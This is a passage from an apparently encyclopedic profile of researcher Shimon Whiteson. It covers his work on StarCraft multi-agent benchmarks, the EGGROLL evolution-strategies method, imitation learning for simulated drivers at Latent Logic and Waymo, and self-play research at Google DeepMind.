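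### The StarCraft benchmarks

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned such battles into a public benchmark, SMAC, so that different groups could compare methods on the same tasks. In each of its 14 scenarios, every agent controls one unit with a limited view, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. The team also released code for several learning methods.

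SMAC became popular, and within a few years the best methods won nearly every battle in most scenarios. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which Whiteson co-authored, tested whether winning required agents to react to what they saw. The team trained agents whose only inputs were the time step and their own identity number, so they could only follow a fixed plan, whatever the enemy did. Yet there were only four maps on which this approach produced no good policy at all, and on several easy maps it did as well as agents with normal observations. SMAC always used the same units and starting positions, so its battles often unfolded in much the same way. High win rates on maps where a fixed plan works are therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate agents with partial information.

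SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions for each battle, and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. With these changes, agents that knew only the time step failed on every map. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's team values with all information except the time step hidden. This raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the average value in the original benchmark, but by at least 12% in SMACv2.

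The new battles were also much harder for normal agents. After 10 million training steps, the learning methods won about as often as they lost against teams of equal size. They rarely won when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. In a harder variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy can be sure of seeing it later, so teammates have to work out where to aim from that agent's behaviour. QMIX and its main rival MAPPO, a policy gradient method with a central critic, struggled to reach even modest win rates in this variant.

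In the main SMACv2 tests, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It won by a wide margin in two scenarios and learned from less experience elsewhere, though it needed more memory, and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped. IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so centralised training with access to the full state had apparently helped MAPPO very little.

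QMIX is still a standard method. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains it for newcomers and notes that it cannot represent every task accurately. StarCraft also remains in use. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) includes battles of five against five, seven against seven and ten against eleven. It is less clear whether QMIX still performs as well as the best newer methods, since the SMACv2 comparison is about four years old.

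### Back to evolution with EGGROLL

The lab's recent work covers a wider range of subjects. Whiteson's 2025 papers listed on ML Anthology include one on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without new trials, and a tutorial on meta-reinforcement learning, where agents learn how to pick up new tasks quickly.

In November 2025 Whiteson also returned to evolution, the subject of his doctorate. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, presented EGGROLL, a way to train networks with billions of weights using evolution strategies. Whiteson and Foerster were the senior authors. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the original's weights towards the alterations that scored well. Unlike NEAT, it keeps the network's layout fixed. If M is a matrix of weights,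 and N copies with alterations E₁ to E_N have scores f₁ to f_N, the update is:

M ← M + α (1/N) Σ fᵢ Eᵢ

Normally each alteration is as large as the matrix itself, which makes big networks very slow to train. EGGROLL instead builds each alteration from two thin matrices A and B with r columns each, as E = ABᵀ/√r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A single alteration can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the sum of many alterations does not have this limit. For billion-parameter models and large populations, EGGROLL trained about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

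Evolution strategies do not need gradients, so Sarkar and colleagues could train a small language model that calculates only with 8-bit whole numbers. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A Transformer, the more common type of model, reached 3.58 with the same number of layers, the same width and ordinary gradient training. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as much computing time, so this approach makes sense only when data is much scarcer than computing power.

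EGGROLL looks more practical for improving the reasoning of existing language models. Given the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% accuracy on a number puzzle called Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. But this model had a recurrent design that leaves more memory for testing copies in parallel. On Transformer models, the two methods performed about equally well.

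In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) helped to explain why such simple alterations are enough. In a simplified mathematical model, the extra noise from using r = 1 shrinks as the matrix gets wider, and is 0.098% at a width of 4,096. They also developed a version of EGGROLL that scores one copy per alteration instead of two. It beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 training settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse when both had the same amount of time.

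### Views on AI

When the University of Oxford asked Whiteson about the biggest opportunity or challenge in AI, he said AI could help with intractable economic, environmental, political and social problems. He saw a risk that it would be "monopolised by the rich and powerful" and so worsen existing inequalities.

In December 2024, Whiteson joined a discussion on Bluesky about students who use AI to outline their reading. He suggested treating the human and computer as "one cognitive unit" that does better than either alone, and said he didn't worry about leaving navigation to Google Maps. His reply did not fully answer the post he was responding to, which argued that students learn to think by making the outlines themselves.

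He does not appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment or extinction risk.

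## Latent Logic, Waymo and Google DeepMind

Whiteson and his colleague João Messias founded Latent Logic in 2017 to commercialise Whiteson's work on imitation learning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019). Messias had worked on the TERESA robot, and the two planned to build robots for care facilities before turning to self-driving cars. The company was apparently called Morpheus Labs at first. An old DeepAI profile lists Whiteson as chief scientist of Morpheus Labs, and femtech.health's *Latent Logic Company* gives this as the original name.

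Latent Logic sold simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which it called virtual humans. Crowe (2019), in *Waymo buys Latent Logic for simulation of human behavior*, quoted the company's archived website, where Latent Logic promised that customers could connect them to whatever simulator they already used. The company also had grants from Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, to take part in two research projects on testing self-driving cars in simulation.

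Waymo announced the purchase on 12 December 2019 and did not disclose the price. The University of Oxford's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles* says that Whiteson, Messias, chief executive Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes and key technical staff would join Waymo, and that the team would stay in Oxford as Waymo's first European engineering hub.

### Why simulated drivers drift

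The easiest way to fill a driving simulator with traffic is to replay a recording. This works as long as the self-driving car does what the car in the recording did. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind cannot react and hits it. Programmers can instead write rules for simulated drivers, but Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) objected in *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* that such rules take a lot of work to write, do not carry over to new places and miss the variety of human behaviour.

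Latent Logic used imitation learning instead. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts a policy π to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a.

This method's weakness is that it trains the policy only on states that human drivers reached. Suppose a simulated driver steers slightly too far to the left. People seldom do this without correcting it, so the recordings contain few examples of the new position, and the policy's next action is less reliable. A second error takes the car even further from the recorded states. Researchers call this problem covariate shift.

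Suppose a driver acts five times per second and has a 1% chance at each step of making its first mistake. After that mistake, it gets every later step wrong too. In 10 seconds it takes 50 steps and gets about 11 of them wrong on average. In 20 seconds it gets about 37 wrong, more than three times as many. A driver that always recovered at once would average 0.5 mistakes in 10 seconds and 1 in 20 seconds.

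### Learning from traffic video

The 2018 paper, by researchers at Latent Logic, Oxford and Delft, describes the company's approach. Behbahani and colleagues took 850 minutes of footage from an ordinary traffic camera at a roundabout in Purmerend, the Netherlands. Their software detected the road users in each frame, used a satellite image to locate them on the ground, and linked the detections into about 10,000 car tracks. They then rebuilt the roundabout in a game engine, where simulated drivers could learn by practising among replayed traffic.

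To avoid compounding errors, they built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which lets the policy drive in the simulator during training. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the policy rather than a human. The policy's reward is −log D, which is only 0.11 when D is 90% but 2.30 when D is 10%. A policy that strays into unnatural positions therefore gets little reward, and reinforcement learning trains it to avoid them.

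However, an untrained driver makes mistakes almost immediately, so the discriminator recognises it easily and gives it little useful guidance. Horizon GAIL, the company's solution, starts each attempt from a recorded state and at first lets the driver act for only one step. It adds another step after every 100 rounds of training. A critic network estimates the reward that would have followed the cut-off.

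In tests of 4,000 time steps, Horizon GAIL matched the speeds and positions of the real cars better than behavioural cloning, ordinary GAIL and the multi-agent version, PS-GAIL. It also had the fewest collisions. Behavioural cloning drifted off course as expected, but still compared well with the other two GAIL methods, whose training was unstable. Behbahani and colleagues attributed behavioural cloning's performance to the large amount of data.

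The company's website called its virtual humans "completely realistic", which goes well beyond this evidence. The experiment covered one roundabout, and the policy controlled only cars, while pedestrians and other road users followed their recorded movements. The team's tracking software also made errors, breaking 43 hand-labelled tracks into 97, though two rival trackers did worse, producing 129 and 400. The team discarded every track that contained a collision, assuming it was a tracking error, so the policy could not have learned from any real crash.

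### Symphony

Waymo had much better data, because its own cars record the traffic around them. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 1.1 million recorded 30-second segments, plus 64,500 shorter ones from the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Whiteson was one of the paper's senior authors.

Even with so much data, drivers trained by behavioural cloning often crashed. Symphony corrects them while the simulation is running. At test time it runs 16 copies of a scene in parallel, each with different randomly sampled actions for the drivers. Every two seconds it uses a discriminator to rank the copies by realism, deletes the worse half and duplicates the rest. During training it does the same with four copies, and the policy learns from the results.

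This selection can make traffic too uniform. If right turns are harder to simulate than driving straight, copies with right turns will look less realistic and disappear more often. Symphony therefore has another network choose each driver's route before the simulation starts, matching how often people choose such routes. All 16 copies use the same routes, so the selection cannot favour easy routes.

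In the main test, learned policies controlled two vehicles for ten seconds, one of them in the place of the Waymo car. Igl and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with MGAIL, a form of GAIL that trains the policy by passing the discriminator's gradients back through the simulator. These are some of the results on Waymo's private data:

| Method | Simulations with a collision | Time off the road | Mismatch in turns |
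|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.99% | 0.40% | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 16.65% | 2.16% | 2.82 |
| Behavioural cloning with selection | 1.84% | 0.35% | 5.28 |
| Behavioural cloning with selection and routes | 1.80% | 0.34% | 1.24 |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 0.83% | 1.88 |
| MGAIL with selection and routes | 2.40% | 0.70% | 2.35 |

The last column compares how sharply the simulated and recorded cars turned where the road branched. A value of zero would be a perfect match. The replayed recordings include some apparent collisions, due to factors such as errors in perceiving distant objects and the use of simple boxes instead of the vehicles' actual outlines.

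Selection removed most of the collisions but distorted the mix of turns. Choosing routes in advance corrected this. Other results give less support for routes. On the public data, plain behavioural cloning matched the mix of turns best, although it collided in about 25% of simulations, against 5% for the full method. When Igl and colleagues doubled the simulations to 20 seconds, adding routes to behavioural cloning with selection raised the collision rate from 6.05% to 7.76%. Adding routes also raised the rate, from 4.17% to 5.18%, when the policy controlled eight vehicles.

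Symphony's selection is suitable for a simulator but not for a car on the road, because it deletes a driver's action based on where the action led, and a real car cannot undo its last two seconds of driving.

### Adding rewards to imitation

The self-driving car itself can also learn by imitation, but safe driving then depends on what the recordings happen to contain. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper Whiteson co-wrote, added reinforcement learning for the situations that recordings seldom cover. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method. Apart from a term that encourages varied actions, it maximises:

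E[Σ γᵗrₜ] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected return from the policy's own driving in the simulator. The second part rewards agreement with human drivers, and λ sets its weight. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, while in unfamiliar ones it relies mostly on the reward.

The reward can be simple because the model learns ordinary driving through imitation. A car loses nothing if it stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. At half a metre from another vehicle it loses 0.5 points, and at the edge of the road it loses 1 point. It gets no points for reaching its destination or obeying traffic lights.

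Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in each one. All the methods did best when they trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which recalls Whiteson's earlier work on rare events. In the results for this training set, a failure means a collision or leaving the road:

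| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Distance relative to human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than SAC. But on the full test set, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC and covered more distance. SAC covered even less distance than BC-SAC and failed more often, so caution alone does not explain BC-SAC's gain. Lu and colleagues also found that a small reward for progress made the car cover more distance with little loss of safety.

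The other road users in these tests were replayed from recordings and could not react to the car, so some failures were not the policy's fault. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 happened because the car had departed from the recording and a replayed road user ran into it, compared with 6 of 40 MGAIL failures. BC-SAC may therefore be somewhat safer than its failure rate suggests. Lu and colleagues proposed using simulated road users that react, which Symphony provides.

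### The Sim Agents Challenge

In 2023 Waymo opened the problem to outside researchers with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. ML Anthology lists Whiteson as a co-author of the paper that introduced it. Entrants receive a map and about a second of recorded movement, and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users.

The score depends on how probable the real outcome was, based on the 32 simulations. If a real car slowed to walking pace and none of the simulated ones did, the entry loses points. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the score combines nine measures of movement, interaction with others and use of the road, and collisions count more than most.

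An entry can therefore lose points by driving better than the recording. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) gives an example in which sensor noise made a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy trained with reinforcement learning stayed on the road in every simulation but scored much lower than one trained only to imitate. The paper estimates that such cases make up about 6% of scenarios. By then, Waymo's organisers had indicated that they would revise the scoring for 2025.

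According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but researchers can still submit entries to the leaderboards. Scores at the top are now very close. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1, which learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, a combination similar to that of Lu and colleagues. It scored 0.7855 on the 2025 leaderboard, against 0.7852 for its rival TrajTok. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) points out that most of the leading models give users no control over how the simulated drivers behave. The paper's own model offers that control but scored only 0.7145.

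### Whiteson's roles at Waymo

Sources give Whiteson different titles at Waymo. A speaker profile on Underline, a conference-presentation website, calls him Head of Research at Waymo UK. Elsewhere he appears as a Staff Research Scientist and, from January 2024, a Senior Staff Research Scientist. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025) also gives the latter title. These titles do not necessarily conflict, because "Staff" and "Senior Staff" are grades at many technology companies, while "Head of Research" describes a job. He still led a group in 2025, when he advertised on Bluesky for an engineer to join "my team at Waymo Research" (Whiteson, 2025).

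Whiteson has described himself as a "self-driving skeptic" who became a "true believer". He was a Waymo employee at the time, which gave him a close view of the technology but also a stake in its success.

### Self-play at Google DeepMind

In spring 2026 Whiteson left Waymo to become a Director of Research at Google DeepMind, while keeping his chair at Oxford. The fullest description of his new job is in *Fireside Chat with Shimon Whiteson*, an advertisement for an online talk meant partly to attract recruits. The advertisement is from Rora, an agency that helps people with science PhDs negotiate job offers. According to the advertisement, Whiteson was to build a multi-agent learning team from scratch and use self-play to train virtual and physical agents whose abilities are "not constrained by static datasets". It does not name any particular algorithm or task.

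In self-play, agents train with or against copies or earlier versions of themselves. As an agent improves, its partners and opponents improve too, so it keeps meeting new problems without anyone recording more data. Whiteson had built Latent Logic on imitation learning, which has no such source of new experience.

Agents trained by self-play, only with each other, may learn conventions that differ from those of the people they must deal with. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, but the agents may settle on the side that local drivers don't use.

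In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated drivers trained by self-play alone scored 0.68 for realism on the Sim Agents test, and their speeds and acceleration were especially unnatural. Adding a small amount of human data raised the score to 0.725, and more data hardly changed it. An imitation-based model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it crashed more often and completed fewer trips.
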